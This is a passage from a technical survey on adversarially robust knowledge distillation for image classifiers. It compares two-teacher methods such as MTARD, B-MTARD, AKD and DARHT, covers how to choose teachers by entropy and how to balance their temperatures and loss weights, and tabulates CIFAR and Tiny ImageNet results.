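| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 36.9% | 45.37% |

The most robust teacher produced students that were 3.3 points less robust than a network trained without a teacher. Zi and colleagues had attributed results like this to teachers that are too large for their students, but the three WideResNet-28-10 teachers are the same size and their students' robust accuracy ranges from 42.05% to 48.50%.

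The transferable share tracks the outcome much better. It is the share of training images on which a perturbation aimed at the student also disturbs the teacher. An image counts if the teacher's output on the student's adversarial input is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the teacher's output under a direct attack as to its output on the clean image. When the share is low, the teacher's output barely changes on the student's adversarial inputs, and the teacher labels them with great confidence. Students of such teachers overfit, and their robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while their robust accuracy on training images keeps rising.

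Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer an explanation. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and tested every network on the CIFAR-10 training set at the epoch where its robust test accuracy peaked. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under ten-step PGD. Of the 50,000 training images, 5,217 were robustly unlearnable for ResNet-18, 8,979 for the smaller MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can therefore be robustly correct and confident on images that a smaller student cannot learn to classify robustly.

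Their theory shows what happens next in a simplified setting with two classes. Some training images contain a robust feature that the student can use, and a few contain one that it cannot represent at all. Every image also contains random noise of its own. If $z$ is the student's output in favour of the correct class, $z_T$ is the teacher's and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the gradient of the distillation loss is

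$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\sigma(z)-\sigma(z_T)$$

On an ordinary image, $z$ grows as the student learns the usable feature, and the gradient shrinks. On an unlearnable image, $z$ starts near 0, so $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.5. If the teacher is confident, $\sigma(z_T)$ is near 1 and the gradient is about −0.5. Learning the usable feature doesn't reduce this gradient, so the student can only reduce it by memorising that image's noise. If the teacher is undecided, $\sigma(z_T)$ is 0.5 and there is almost no gradient.

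Lee and Chung prove that a student's robust test error approaches zero when it learns from the undecided teacher, but stays at about one half or more, no better than guessing, when it learns from the confident one. The proof assumes a two-layer network that cannot represent the unlearnable feature, whereas real networks have no sharp boundary between features they can and cannot represent. It also measures test error only on images with the usable feature.

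The experiments on real images support the mechanism, though. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, then adversarially trained a ResNet-18. It reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy was almost the same throughout training as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images seriously damaged robust test accuracy. So the network seems to memorise the unlearnable images whatever their labels, and to gain little from them.

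### Selecting by entropy

This leads to a rule that Lee and Chung call the Unlearnable-Entropy Criterion: prefer a robust teacher that is uncertain about the images the student can't learn. Finding the exact set takes 60 networks, so they approximate it with one. They adversarially train a single network, keep the version with the highest robust accuracy, and collect the set $U$ of training images that it misclassifies under ten-step PGD. They then run the perturbed images $x_i'$ through each candidate teacher $T$ and average the entropy of its labels:

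$$H(T)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\Big(-\sum_k T_k(x_i')\log T_k(x_i')\Big)$$

Across 19 public robust models, the teachers' entropy was positively correlated with their students' robust accuracy, while the teachers' own AutoAttack accuracy was negatively correlated with it. Lee and Chung then compared two teachers using five distillation methods. A WideResNet-70-16 with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy had an entropy of 0.059, and its students averaged 84.33% clean and 40.68% AutoAttack accuracy. A WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71% AutoAttack accuracy had an entropy of 1.882, and its students averaged 85.10% clean and 50.59% AutoAttack accuracy.

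Part of that ten-point gap comes from testing students at the end of training. By then, the students of the low-entropy teacher had lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy from their peak, compared with 0.53 points for the others. Adding these losses back shrinks the gap under 20-step PGD from about 12.5 points to about 5.8. Keeping the student's best checkpoint, as Zhao and colleagues do, therefore removes roughly half of the gap, but the choice of teacher still matters.

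High entropy is a sensible criterion only among teachers that are already robust enough. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student architecture could become through adversarial training alone. Without that filter, the criterion would favor a network that gives every class the same probability, which has the highest possible entropy but gives the student nothing to learn from. Raising a teacher's temperature isn't a substitute for choosing a high-entropy teacher, because it makes the labels less certain on every image, including those the student can learn.

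All of these experiments used one robust teacher and no clean teacher. In a scheme like MTARD, the robust teacher labels the adversarial inputs, so the rule should carry over to it directly. It is less clear whether the rule applies to the clean teacher. Its predictions are close to certain on training images, probably including most of the unlearnable ones, but they only train the student to classify those images without a perturbation, which is much easier.

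Some indirect evidence suggests that confident labels do less harm on clean images. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* also tests a loss on clean images that gives most weight to those where the robust teacher is overconfident under attack. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher (63.38% AutoAttack accuracy), adding this loss raised the student's clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy only from 50.35% to 49.72%. But the labels came from the robust teacher, so a separate clean teacher could behave differently.

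### The clean teacher in AKD

Maroto and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of teacher types. In most of their tests, the teacher and student are both ResNet-18s, the student trains for 50 epochs against seven-step PGD at 8/255, and the CIFAR-10 results are averages of four runs. In AKD, the teachers label the adversarial input, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of their labels relative to the correct label. The teachers in the table stopped training at epoch 20, or at epoch 30 in the rows with $\alpha=0.75$.

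| Teacher | $\alpha$ | Student's clean accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (adversarial training) | – | 84.22% | 46.99% |
| normally trained | 0.5 | 86.28% | 44.63% |
| normally trained | 0.6 | 86.22% | 39.80% |
| four normally trained | 0.5 | 86.91% | 45.64% |
| four normally trained | 0.6 | 87.27% | 43.36% |
| adversarially trained at 2/255 | 0.5 | 86.25% | 46.13% |
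| adversarially trained at 2/255 | 0.6 | 86.59% | 45.42% |
| adversarially trained at 8/255 | 0.5 | 83.13% | 47.33% |
| adversarially trained at 8/255 | 0.75 | 82.70% | 47.66% |
| four adversarially trained at 8/255 | 0.75 | 82.96% | 47.96% |

**Mixing in the correct label.** The student's performance is very sensitive to $\alpha$ for the normally trained teacher. Raising this teacher's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the student's robust accuracy by almost five points and did not improve its clean accuracy. Performance is much less sensitive to the robust teacher's weight, and the student was slightly more robust at 0.75 than at 0.5.

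**A small perturbation limit.** Maroto and colleagues also trained teachers adversarially at 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. In their main comparison, the 2/255 teacher's student reaches 86.59% clean and 45.42% AutoAttack accuracy, against 86.28% and 44.63% for the normally trained teacher's student. This understates the benefit, because the comparison uses $\alpha=0.6$ with the 2/255 teacher and $\alpha=0.5$ with the normal one. With $\alpha=0.5$ for both, the students' clean accuracies are within 0.03 points of each other, and the 2/255 teacher's student is 1.5 points more robust. With $\alpha=0.6$ for both, it is 5.6 points more robust. Training the teacher at 16/255 lowered the student's clean accuracy to 82.15% at $\alpha=0.5$ without making it more robust.

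The likely reason is that a 2/255 teacher makes fewer mistakes on the student's adversarial inputs. If so, the benefit should mostly disappear when the teacher receives only clean images. Maroto and colleagues' experiments with RSLAD, which queries the teacher on the clean image, suggest that it does. The student reached 85.47% clean and 46.39% AutoAttack accuracy with a normally trained teacher, and 85.40% and 46.51% with a 2/255 teacher. A clean teacher in MTARD also receives only clean images, so small-perturbation training is probably worth the extra computation only in methods that blend the teachers on adversarial inputs.

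**Ensembles.** Averaging four normally trained teachers that differed only in their random starting weights raised the student's clean accuracy by 0.6 points and its robust accuracy by 1.0 point at $\alpha=0.5$. With four robust teachers, both gains were about 0.3 points, less than two standard deviations between runs. The ensemble of robust teachers was less accurate than a single robust model, with 81.86% against 84.22% on clean images and 52.74% against 53.56% under seven-step PGD. The benefit therefore seems to come from the averaged labels rather than from a stronger teacher.

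**Early stopping.** With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher, the student was most robust when the teacher's training stopped partway, but the student's clean accuracy was lower than with a fully trained teacher. Maroto and colleagues suggest that late in training the teacher memorises images and becomes overconfident, which fits Lee and Chung's explanation. But with a WideResNet-28 teacher and student and much heavier data augmentation, stopping the teacher at epoch 100 lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6. Maroto and colleagues think augmentation delays memorisation, leaving little for early stopping to prevent.

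### Teachers with different architectures: DARHT

In *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*, Deng, Palmer and colleagues (2024) instead choose teachers with different architectures. An adversarial example that fools one network often fools others with similar architectures. Such examples transfer less well between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Their method, DARHT, uses teachers of both kinds, so an attack that fools one is less likely to fool the other.

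At each step DARHT trains on either the clean image or its adversarial version, with equal probability, and every teacher labels whichever input comes up. The student has a separate set of output logits for each teacher, plus its own logits, which learn from the correct label. This spares it from matching two conflicting labels with the same output. Each teacher's loss has a weight that depends on its cross-entropy error on the current input. The formula reduces to the probability that the teacher gives the correct class, divided by the sum of those probabilities over all teachers:

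$$w_j=\frac{T_{j,y}(x)}{\sum_i T_{i,y}(x)}$$

In the earlier three-class example, the clean teacher gives the correct class 2% and the robust teacher gives it 55%. DARHT would give the clean teacher only 3.5% of the weight, so it largely avoids the bad label that an equal blend produces.

Deng and colleagues tested four sets of adversarially trained teachers on a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. APGD is AutoAttack's self-tuning form of PGD.

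| Teachers | Clean accuracy | PGD | APGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two WideResNet-70 | 63.6% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| two vision transformers | 63.8% | 22.6% | 21.0% | 23.0% |
| one of each | 65.4% | 23.7% | 22.9% | 23.3% |
| two of each | 67.1% | 25.9% | 24.3% | 24.5% |

The mixed pair beat both matched pairs in every column. The four-teacher set did better still, but it wasn't compared with a set of four similar teachers, so the extra gain may come from the number of teachers rather than their variety. Varying the training method instead of the architecture made little difference. On CIFAR-10, teachers trained with two different adversarial methods gave 91.9% clean accuracy and 50.6% accuracy under PGD, against 91.6% and 49.9% for teachers trained with one.

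To check the explanation, Deng and colleagues took 1,000 images that all the teachers classified correctly and attacked the student. Of the perturbations that fooled the student, 39.58% also fooled the teachers in the mixed pair, compared with 46.48% for two ResNets and 49.81% for two transformers. These rates measure transfer from the student to its teachers, not between the teachers.

This need not contradict the earlier finding that a high transferable share is good. Deng and colleagues count perturbations that make the teacher wrong, whereas the transferable share counts those that shift its output, which may only make it less certain. A teacher that stays correct but becomes less confident on the student's adversarial inputs would do well on both measures.

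Against other methods on CIFAR-100, DARHT with one WideResNet-70 and one transformer did well on clean accuracy.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | CW | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 58.25% | 31.19% | 28.21% | 30.52% | 29.48% |
| MTARD | 64.30% | 24.95% | 23.42% | 24.06% | 28.25% |
| DARHT | 66.98% | 27.90% | 27.80% | 24.70% | 29.94% |

DARHT beats MTARD in every column, though by only 0.6 points under APGD. RSLAD is much less accurate on clean images but 5.8 points more robust under APGD. The headline gains in weighted robust accuracy under APGD are relative increases of at least 3.26% on CIFAR-10, 3.66% on CIFAR-100 and 25.75% on Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes). The CIFAR-100 gain is 1.6 points in absolute terms.

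These comparisons warrant caution. Deng and colleagues describe a ten-step PGD attack, while the PGD figures for RSLAD and MTARD use 20 steps. They also tested with only two of the attacks in the AutoAttack ensemble, APGD and Square Attack. DARHT's student averages several passes with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and randomness at test time can make gradient attacks look weaker than they are.

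The Tiny ImageNet result is the least convincing. MTARD reached only 40.90% clean accuracy in Deng and colleagues' reproduction, but Zhao and colleagues report 52.98% with a similar student, and 19.36% under CW. Both of Zhao and colleagues' figures are higher than DARHT's 48.20% and 17.32%. The set-ups differ, but most of the 25.75% gain probably comes from a weak baseline.

### A selection procedure

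These results suggest the following order of work for a two-teacher method with routed inputs.

1. Train the student architecture with no teacher, once normally and once adversarially. Hold out some training images for choosing checkpoints, so that the test set plays no part in the selection.
2. List the robust models that beat the adversarially trained student on AutoAttack. Use their robust accuracy only as this minimum requirement, not as a ranking.
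3. Collect the training images that the adversarially trained student misclassifies under PGD, and compute each candidate's entropy on them. Keep the two or three candidates with the highest entropy, checking that they remain accurate and reasonably confident on the other images.
4. Start with a small clean teacher whose clean accuracy is a few points above what the student is likely to reach. The normally trained network from step 1 will often do.
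5. Train a student with each combination, changing one teacher at a time, and record clean and robust accuracy separately. Most of the differences between teachers in B-MTARD and AKD are around one point or less, so repeat the best combinations with several random seeds.
6. Try early-stopped teachers or ensembles only after that, since their gains are smaller and less consistent.

If the method blends teachers on adversarial inputs, as AKD does, step 4 changes. A teacher trained at 2/255 is a better choice than a normally trained one, and the correct label should keep about half the weight.

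### What the second teacher costs

A small clean teacher adds little compute to each training step. Suppose a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. For each image, ten-step PGD on the student then takes as much compute as 30 forward passes, and the update on the clean and adversarial versions takes as much as 6 more. A clean teacher the same size as the student adds one forward pass to these 36, or just under 3%. A teacher whose forward pass takes ten times as much compute adds 28%, which is a lot for a teacher that may make the student worse.

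With common augmentation, the clean teacher's outputs can be computed once and stored, so the teacher doesn't have to run during training. Padding an image by 4 pixels and cropping it at random gives 81 positions, and flipping doubles that to 162 views. Storing ten logits for every view of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 81 million numbers, or about 324 megabytes at 32-bit precision. MTARD can't store the robust teacher's outputs this way because the adversarial input changes at every step.

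Maroto and colleagues estimate that adversarially training a teacher with seven-step PGD takes eight times as much compute as normal training, while training one with FFGSM, a fast one-step attack, takes only twice as much. Four FFGSM teachers therefore take about as much compute as one PGD teacher. The student of the four FFGSM teachers had higher clean accuracy than the student of the single PGD teacher (84.05% against 82.70%) and nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy (47.51% against 47.66%).

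A normally trained clean teacher takes even less compute to train, and public robust models can remove the need to train the robust one. The search for a good pair of teachers then takes the most compute, because testing each pair requires another full adversarial training run of the student.

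## Balancing the two teachers during training

Zhao and colleagues warned in their first paper that one teacher can dominate, so that the student learns little from the other or even forgets what it had learned from it. B-MTARD uses two methods to prevent this. Entropy-Based Balance adjusts the teachers' temperatures until their labels are about equally uncertain. Normalization Loss Balance adjusts the loss weights so that the student makes about equal progress on both losses. MTARD already included the second method, under the name Adaptive Normalization Loss.

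With both controls, the student minimises

$$w_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T_c^{\tau_c}(x)\big)+w_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T_r^{\tau_r}(x')\big)$$

Here $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the loss weights for the clean and robust teachers, and $\tau_c$ and $\tau_r$ are their temperatures. The student's temperature stays at 1.

### Knowledge scale

To compare the teachers, Zhao and colleagues define a teacher's "knowledge scale" as the KL divergence between its output and that of an untrained network. They assume that an untrained network gives each of the $C$ classes the same probability, $1/C$. The definition then reduces to

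$$K=\sum_k T_k\log\frac{T_k}{1/C}=\log C+\sum_k T_k\log T_k=\log C-H(T)$$

where $H(T)$ is the entropy of the teacher's label. With ten classes, $\log C$ is 2.303. A hard label has the highest possible scale, 2.303, and a label that spreads its probability evenly has a scale of zero.

The teacher's weights are fixed, so the only way to change its entropy on a given image is to change its temperature. Let $p_k$ be the softmax probabilities of the logits $z_k$ at temperature $\tau$, and let $Z=\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}$. Substituting $\log p_k=z_k/\tau-\log Z$ into the entropy gives

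$$H=\log Z-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k p_k z_k,\qquad \frac{dH}{d\tau}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(z)}{\tau^3}$$

$\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$ is the variance of the logits, with each logit weighted by its probability. A variance is never negative, so entropy never falls as the temperature rises, and it stays constant only if all the logits are equal. Zhao and colleagues write the derivative in a longer form and use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that it isn't negative. With the earlier logits of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 increases the entropy from 0.018 to 0.68 and lowers the same teacher's knowledge scale from 1.08 to 0.42.

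### The temperature update

Entropy-Based Balance tries to minimise the gap between the two entropies, $|H_r-H_c|$, where $H_c$ is the clean teacher's entropy on clean inputs and $H_r$ is the robust teacher's entropy on adversarial inputs. Gradient descent would use the derivative above, but Zhao and colleagues replace it with the constant 1 to keep the updates stable. Only its sign remains:

$$\tau_c\leftarrow\tau_c-0.001\,\mathrm{sign}(H_c-H_r),\qquad \tau_r\leftarrow\tau_r-0.001\,\mathrm{sign}(H_r-H_c)$$

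Each update lowers the less certain teacher's temperature by 0.001 and raises the more certain teacher's by 0.001, regardless of the size of the difference in certainty. Both temperatures normally start at 1 and must stay between 1 and 10. Below that range the labels would approach hard labels, and above it they would approach a uniform distribution. The update needs only logits the teachers have already produced, so it adds almost no computation. It also works with stored clean-teacher logits, which the training code can soften at any temperature.

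Zhao and colleagues measured both teachers' scales on CIFAR-10 in the final training epoch, with and without the control. Subtracting each scale from 2.303 gives the mean entropy.

| Teacher | Scale without balancing | Entropy | Scale with balancing | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 (clean) | 2.2518 | 0.05 | 1.2480 | 1.05 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (robust) | 1.3379 | 0.96 | 1.3249 | 0.98 |

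In practice, the temperature control mostly softens the clean teacher's labels. The rule would lower the robust teacher's temperature because that teacher is less certain, but that temperature already starts at its minimum.

As a simplified example, suppose a teacher gives one class a high probability and divides the rest equally among the other nine. An entropy of 0.05 then corresponds to 99.4% for the top class, and an entropy of 1.05 to about 77%. A temperature of a little over 2 would produce that change. At 391 updates per epoch, the control could reach that temperature in about three epochs. Real labels vary more from image to image, so the actual temperature may differ, but the measured entropy gap does close early in training.

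### What softer clean labels do

In Hinton et al.'s distillation, the student trains at the teacher's high temperature and then returns to temperature 1, which sharpens its predictions. In B-MTARD, the student's temperature is always 1, so if the clean teacher's softened label gives the correct class 77% probability, the student learns to output 77%.

This probably helps because it reduces the conflict between the two losses. In the earlier three-class example, the student had to lower its probability for the correct class from 0.98 to 0.55 to match both teachers. At a temperature of about 4.6, the clean teacher's label becomes (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), which has the same entropy as the robust teacher's. The student then only has to lower the probability from 0.58 to 0.55. The correct class still ranks first, so the softer label need not reduce clean accuracy.

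Despite its name, the "knowledge scale" measures only a teacher's confidence. Its formula doesn't contain the correct label, so a teacher that gives 99% to the wrong class scores as highly as one that gives 99% to the right class. Hard labels score highest, although the usual argument for distillation is that soft labels carry more information. Normal and adversarial training produce very different levels of confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with normally trained versions. The normally trained models were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, while the robust models were generally less confident, even on unaltered images. The gap between the ResNet-56 and the WideResNet-34-10 is therefore what one would expect from any pair of normally and adversarially trained teachers.

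A robust teacher can be good even if its confidence is low. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* found that the robust teachers that produced the best students were less certain about the students' adversarial inputs but could still classify them correctly. Mixing increasing amounts of the correct label into one such teacher's output made the student's predictions under attack vary more from one training set to another. Sharpening a robust teacher's labels can therefore do harm, which is a good reason to keep its temperature at 1 or above.

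Entropy-Based Balance also compares only averages. The low-entropy teacher in Lee and Chung's comparison, whose students overfitted badly, would probably look almost perfectly balanced beside the ResNet-56, because both teachers are extremely confident. The method would then leave both temperatures near 1, and the overfitting would remain. So it can't replace choosing a suitable robust teacher.

### The loss weights

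Normalization Loss Balance works on the student's side. It borrows its measure of progress from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, divided each task's current loss by its loss at the start of training:

$$\tilde L_c(t)=\frac{L_c(t)}{L_c(0)},\qquad \tilde L_r(t)=\frac{L_r(t)}{L_r(0)}$$

In B-MTARD, $L_c$ and $L_r$ are the two KL divergences, and $L_c(0)$ and $L_r(0)$ are their values on the first batch. A relative loss of 0.1 means that 10% of the initial mismatch is left. The control gives more weight to the loss that has fallen less:

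$$r_r(t)=\frac{\tilde L_r(t)^\beta}{\tilde L_c(t)^\beta+\tilde L_r(t)^\beta},\qquad w_r(t)=0.025\,r_r(t)+0.975\,w_r(t-1)$$

The clean teacher's weight is $w_c=1-w_r$. The exponent $\beta$ determines how strongly the control reacts to an imbalance.

Suppose the relative loss is 0.1 on clean inputs and 0.5 on adversarial inputs, with $\beta=1$ and equal current weights. The target weight for the adversarial loss is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.833. The new weight is 0.025 × 0.833 + 0.975 × 0.5 = 0.508, so one batch changes the balance very little. But if the relative losses stayed the same, the weight would move halfway to the target in about 27 batches and reach 0.807 after 100. The moving average smooths out noise between batches but follows any trend that lasts an epoch.

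A larger $\beta$ moves the target further from 0.5. With the same relative losses, the adversarial weight's target would be 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.998 at $\beta=4$. At $\beta=0$ it would be 0.5 regardless of the losses.

GradNorm adjusts the loss weights until each task's gradient reaches a chosen size, whereas Normalization Loss Balance does not measure the gradients. Two losses that have fallen by the same proportion can still produce gradients of very different sizes in the student, and B-MTARD would not correct that difference.

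### Dependence on the first batch

Every later weight depends on the losses in the first batch. If the untrained student gave every class the same probability, its initial loss against each teacher would equal that teacher's knowledge scale. On CIFAR-10, that would be about 2.25 for the clean teacher and 1.34 for the robust one. A remaining loss of 0.3 would then be 13% of the initial loss on clean inputs but 22% on adversarial inputs, because the robust teacher's labels were closer to uniform at the start.

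A randomly initialised network doesn't give exactly equal probabilities, so the first-batch losses also depend on the random seed. If the initial clean loss were 3.0 instead of 2.25, every later relative clean loss would be a quarter lower. In the worked example, the target for the adversarial weight would rise from 0.833 to 0.870, and nothing later in training would correct the error. When the initial loss depends sharply on initialisation, Chen and colleagues recommend using a theoretical starting value, such as $\log C$ for cross-entropy. The equivalent here is $\log C-H(T)$, with the teacher's entropy averaged over many training images.

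The two controls also interact. B-MTARD records the initial clean loss when the clean teacher's temperature is 1, then raises that temperature. Against the softened labels, a student that had learned nothing would have a loss of about 1.25, or 55% of the original 2.25. The relative clean loss therefore overstates the student's progress and shifts weight towards the robust teacher. Recomputing the theoretical starting value whenever the temperature changes would remove this bias, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test that.

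### Equal progress may not be the right goal

With $\beta=1$, each loss has a weight proportional to its own relative value. Once the moving average has caught up, the student's update follows the direction

$$\tilde L_c\nabla L_c+\tilde L_r\nabla L_r=\nabla\left(\frac{L_c^2}{2L_c(0)}+\frac{L_r^2}{2L_r(0)}\right)$$

The control is thus roughly equivalent to minimising a fixed objective, the sum of the squared losses, each divided by its starting value. It finds one compromise between the teachers, without accounting for how much clean accuracy a user would give up for a point of robustness.

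KL divergence also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the clean teacher assigns 99.4% probability to the correct class and the student assigns it 80%, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes in both cases. The loss is about 0.2, or nearly 9% of its starting value, even though the student classifies the example correctly. Reducing some of the loss that the control treats as unfinished learning would therefore not improve accuracy.

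A loss can also stop falling because the student can't reduce it further. Chen and colleagues saw this in two facial-attribute tasks, glasses and pose, where the network always predicted the most common class. They noted that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such tasks. The adversarial loss could cause a similar problem, because some training images are too hard for a small student to classify robustly. Normalization Loss Balance would then keep increasing the robust teacher's weight with little or no gain in robustness.

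Users who prefer a different compromise can try a range of fixed weights. They could also multiply $\tilde L_r^\beta$ by a constant before computing the target, and a constant above 1 would favour robustness. Zhao and colleagues tested neither option with B-MTARD.

### Ablations

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with neither control, with each one alone, and with both. They report the gains only in weighted accuracy, so the table shows that measure. The values in the rows with fixed loss weights are the full results minus the reported gains.

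| Teachers' temperatures | Loss weights | PGD, step 2/255 | PGD, step 0.003 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 1 | fixed at 0.5 | 68.18% | 69.92% | 67.37% |
| fixed at 1 | adaptive (MTARD) | 69.05% | 70.48% | 67.97% |
| adaptive | fixed at 0.5 | 69.61% | 71.07% | 68.89% |
| adaptive | adaptive (B-MTARD) | 69.94% | 71.30% | 69.04% |
| RSLAD, robust teacher only | – | 68.97% | 69.86% | 68.33% |

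Adaptive weights add 0.56 to 0.87 points when the temperatures are fixed, but only 0.15 to 0.33 points when the temperatures also adapt. Zhao and colleagues report that adding adaptive temperatures to MTARD gains 0.89, 0.82 and 0.94 points, though their results imply that the last figure, for CW, should be 1.07. Adaptive temperatures alone provide more than 80% of the gain from adapting both weights and temperatures under each attack.

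Without either control, the two-teacher student is 0.8 points worse than RSLAD under the first attack, about the same under the second and one point worse under CW. On this measure, the advantage over a single robust teacher comes from the balancing, mainly from softening the clean teacher's labels.

B-MTARD differs from MTARD only in its temperature control, so comparing their separate clean and AutoAttack results shows the effect of that control. The students on Tiny ImageNet are PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, and MobileNetV2.

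| Student and dataset | MTARD clean | MTARD AutoAttack | B-MTARD clean | B-MTARD AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.36% | 46.18% | 88.20% | 47.44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 64.30% | 21.31% | 65.08% | 23.98% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 52.98% | 16.84% | 56.81% | 17.71% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 89.26% | 41.02% | 89.09% | 44.58% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 67.01% | 21.61% | 66.13% | 24.01% |
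| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 50.50% | 15.06% | 52.98% | 15.68% |

B-MTARD beats MTARD on both clean accuracy and robustness in four of the six cases. In the other two, it loses 0.17 and 0.88 points of clean accuracy but gains 3.56 and 2.40 points of robustness. This is fairly strong evidence that the temperature control does more than trade one measure for the other, at least compared with MTARD. The benefit may not carry over to other methods, since Takahashi and colleagues found that adding both controls to their method lowered its AutoAttack accuracy.

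The ablation compares adaptive temperatures only with a temperature of 1, and adaptive weights only with equal ones. A fixed clean-teacher temperature of 2 or a fixed 0.4/0.6 split might do as well. In multi-task learning, adaptive weights often serve as a way to find good fixed ones. When Chen and colleagues retrained a network with the average weights from a GradNorm run, the retrained network beat GradNorm on segmentation and surface normals but did worse on depth. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) also found that fixed weights taken from an adaptive method could match that method, though they were sometimes less stable. It also found that the adaptive weights settled at constant values late in training.

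### Sweeps over β and the initial temperature

Zhao and colleagues tested four values of $\beta$. In the $\beta=0$ row, the formula reduces to fixed equal weights with adaptive temperatures.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, step 2/255 | Weighted, PGD, step 2/255 | Weighted, PGD, step 0.003 | Weighted, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 69.61% | 71.07% | 68.89% |
| 0.5 | 88.51% | 50.24% | 69.38% | 70.97% | 68.55% |
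| 1 | 88.20% | 51.68% | 69.94% | 71.30% | 69.04% |
| 4 | 89.10% | 50.01% | 69.56% | 71.07% | 68.86% |
| 10 | 88.63% | 49.09% | 68.86% | 70.63% | 68.40% |

Only $\beta=1$ beats fixed equal weights, and $\beta=0.5$ is worse than both $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$. Differences this small could easily come from random variation between training runs, and Zhao and colleagues chose $\beta=1$ because it scored best on the same measure. There is therefore only weak evidence that adaptive loss weights help once the temperatures adapt, at least on CIFAR-10 with this pair of teachers.

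The initial temperature matters more. Zhao and colleagues started both teachers at the same value, with $\beta=1$.

| Initial temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, step 2/255 | CW accuracy | Weighted, PGD, step 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.20% | 51.68% | 49.88% | 69.94% |
| 2 | 88.22% | 51.43% | 49.79% | 69.83% |
| 5 | 89.27% | 47.89% | 43.99% | 68.58% |
| 8 | 88.64% | 46.97% | 42.45% | 67.81% |

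Starting both temperatures at 5 lowers accuracy under CW by almost six points. The control doesn't recover from a bad start because the update rule moves the two temperatures by the same amount in opposite directions, so their sum, here 10, stays constant unless one of them reaches a limit. For two simplified teachers with the entropies measured on CIFAR-10, the temperatures would settle at about 6.7 for the clean teacher and 3.3 for the robust one. Both teachers would then give their top class a probability of only about 25%, which leaves the student with a weak signal. If both temperatures start at 2, they would settle at about 2.7 and 1.3. This is close to where they settle from a start at 1, and the two starts give nearly the same results.

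Adjusting the temperatures equalises the two teachers' entropies, but the starting temperature largely determines how uncertain both teachers end up. Starting at 1 is the sensible default. Zhao and colleagues started at 2 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, which leaves room for the robust teacher's temperature to fall as well.

### What to log

The total loss is a poor guide to balance because, when the weights keep changing, it can fall without the student improving on either clean or adversarial inputs. Zhao and colleagues report that the total loss oscillates less with adaptive weights, but to track balance, both of their papers plot the two relative losses separately, which shows most directly whether one teacher is dominating. The table lists other quantities worth recording once per epoch.

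| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| each KL loss, raw and relative to its start | one keeps falling while the other stalls or rises | move weight towards the stalled loss, and check that it can still improve |
| loss weights | the adversarial weight keeps rising but robust accuracy doesn't | fix the weight at an earlier value |
| each teacher's mean entropy and temperature | a large entropy gap, or a temperature stuck at 10 | change the starting temperature or the teacher |
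| robust teacher's entropy on images the student gets wrong under attack | close to zero | choose a different robust teacher |
| each teacher's accuracy on the inputs it labels | confident but often wrong | replace the teacher, since balancing can't correct its labels |
| size of each loss's gradient, multiplied by its weight | one is several times larger than the other | lower that loss's weight |
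| clean and PGD accuracy on held-out images | clean accuracy rises while PGD accuracy falls | lower the clean teacher's weight or stop earlier |

Computing the gradient sizes is the only step that takes much extra compute. Chen and colleagues computed them only for the last layer that all tasks shared, which added about 5% to training time in one of their experiments. Here the two losses share the whole student, so its final layer is the natural choice, and measuring every few hundred batches would add very little training time.

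A practitioner can also use the logs to check whether the controls are necessary. After one B-MTARD run, they can average the temperatures and loss weights over the later epochs and train a second student from scratch with these averages fixed. If the second student matches the first on both clean and robust accuracy, later experiments can use the fixed values, which are simpler to reproduce and easier to adjust towards more clean accuracy or more robustness.

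## Methods that change how the teachers and student interact

In MTARD and B-MTARD, the teachers stay frozen and influence the student only through their labels. Newer designs drop one or both of these restrictions by continuing to train the robust teacher or by having the student match the teachers' internal features as well as their outputs. Two-teacher training has also spread to vision-language models, where the clean teacher is usually the original, non-robust model.

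### CIARD: learning from the clean teacher's mistakes

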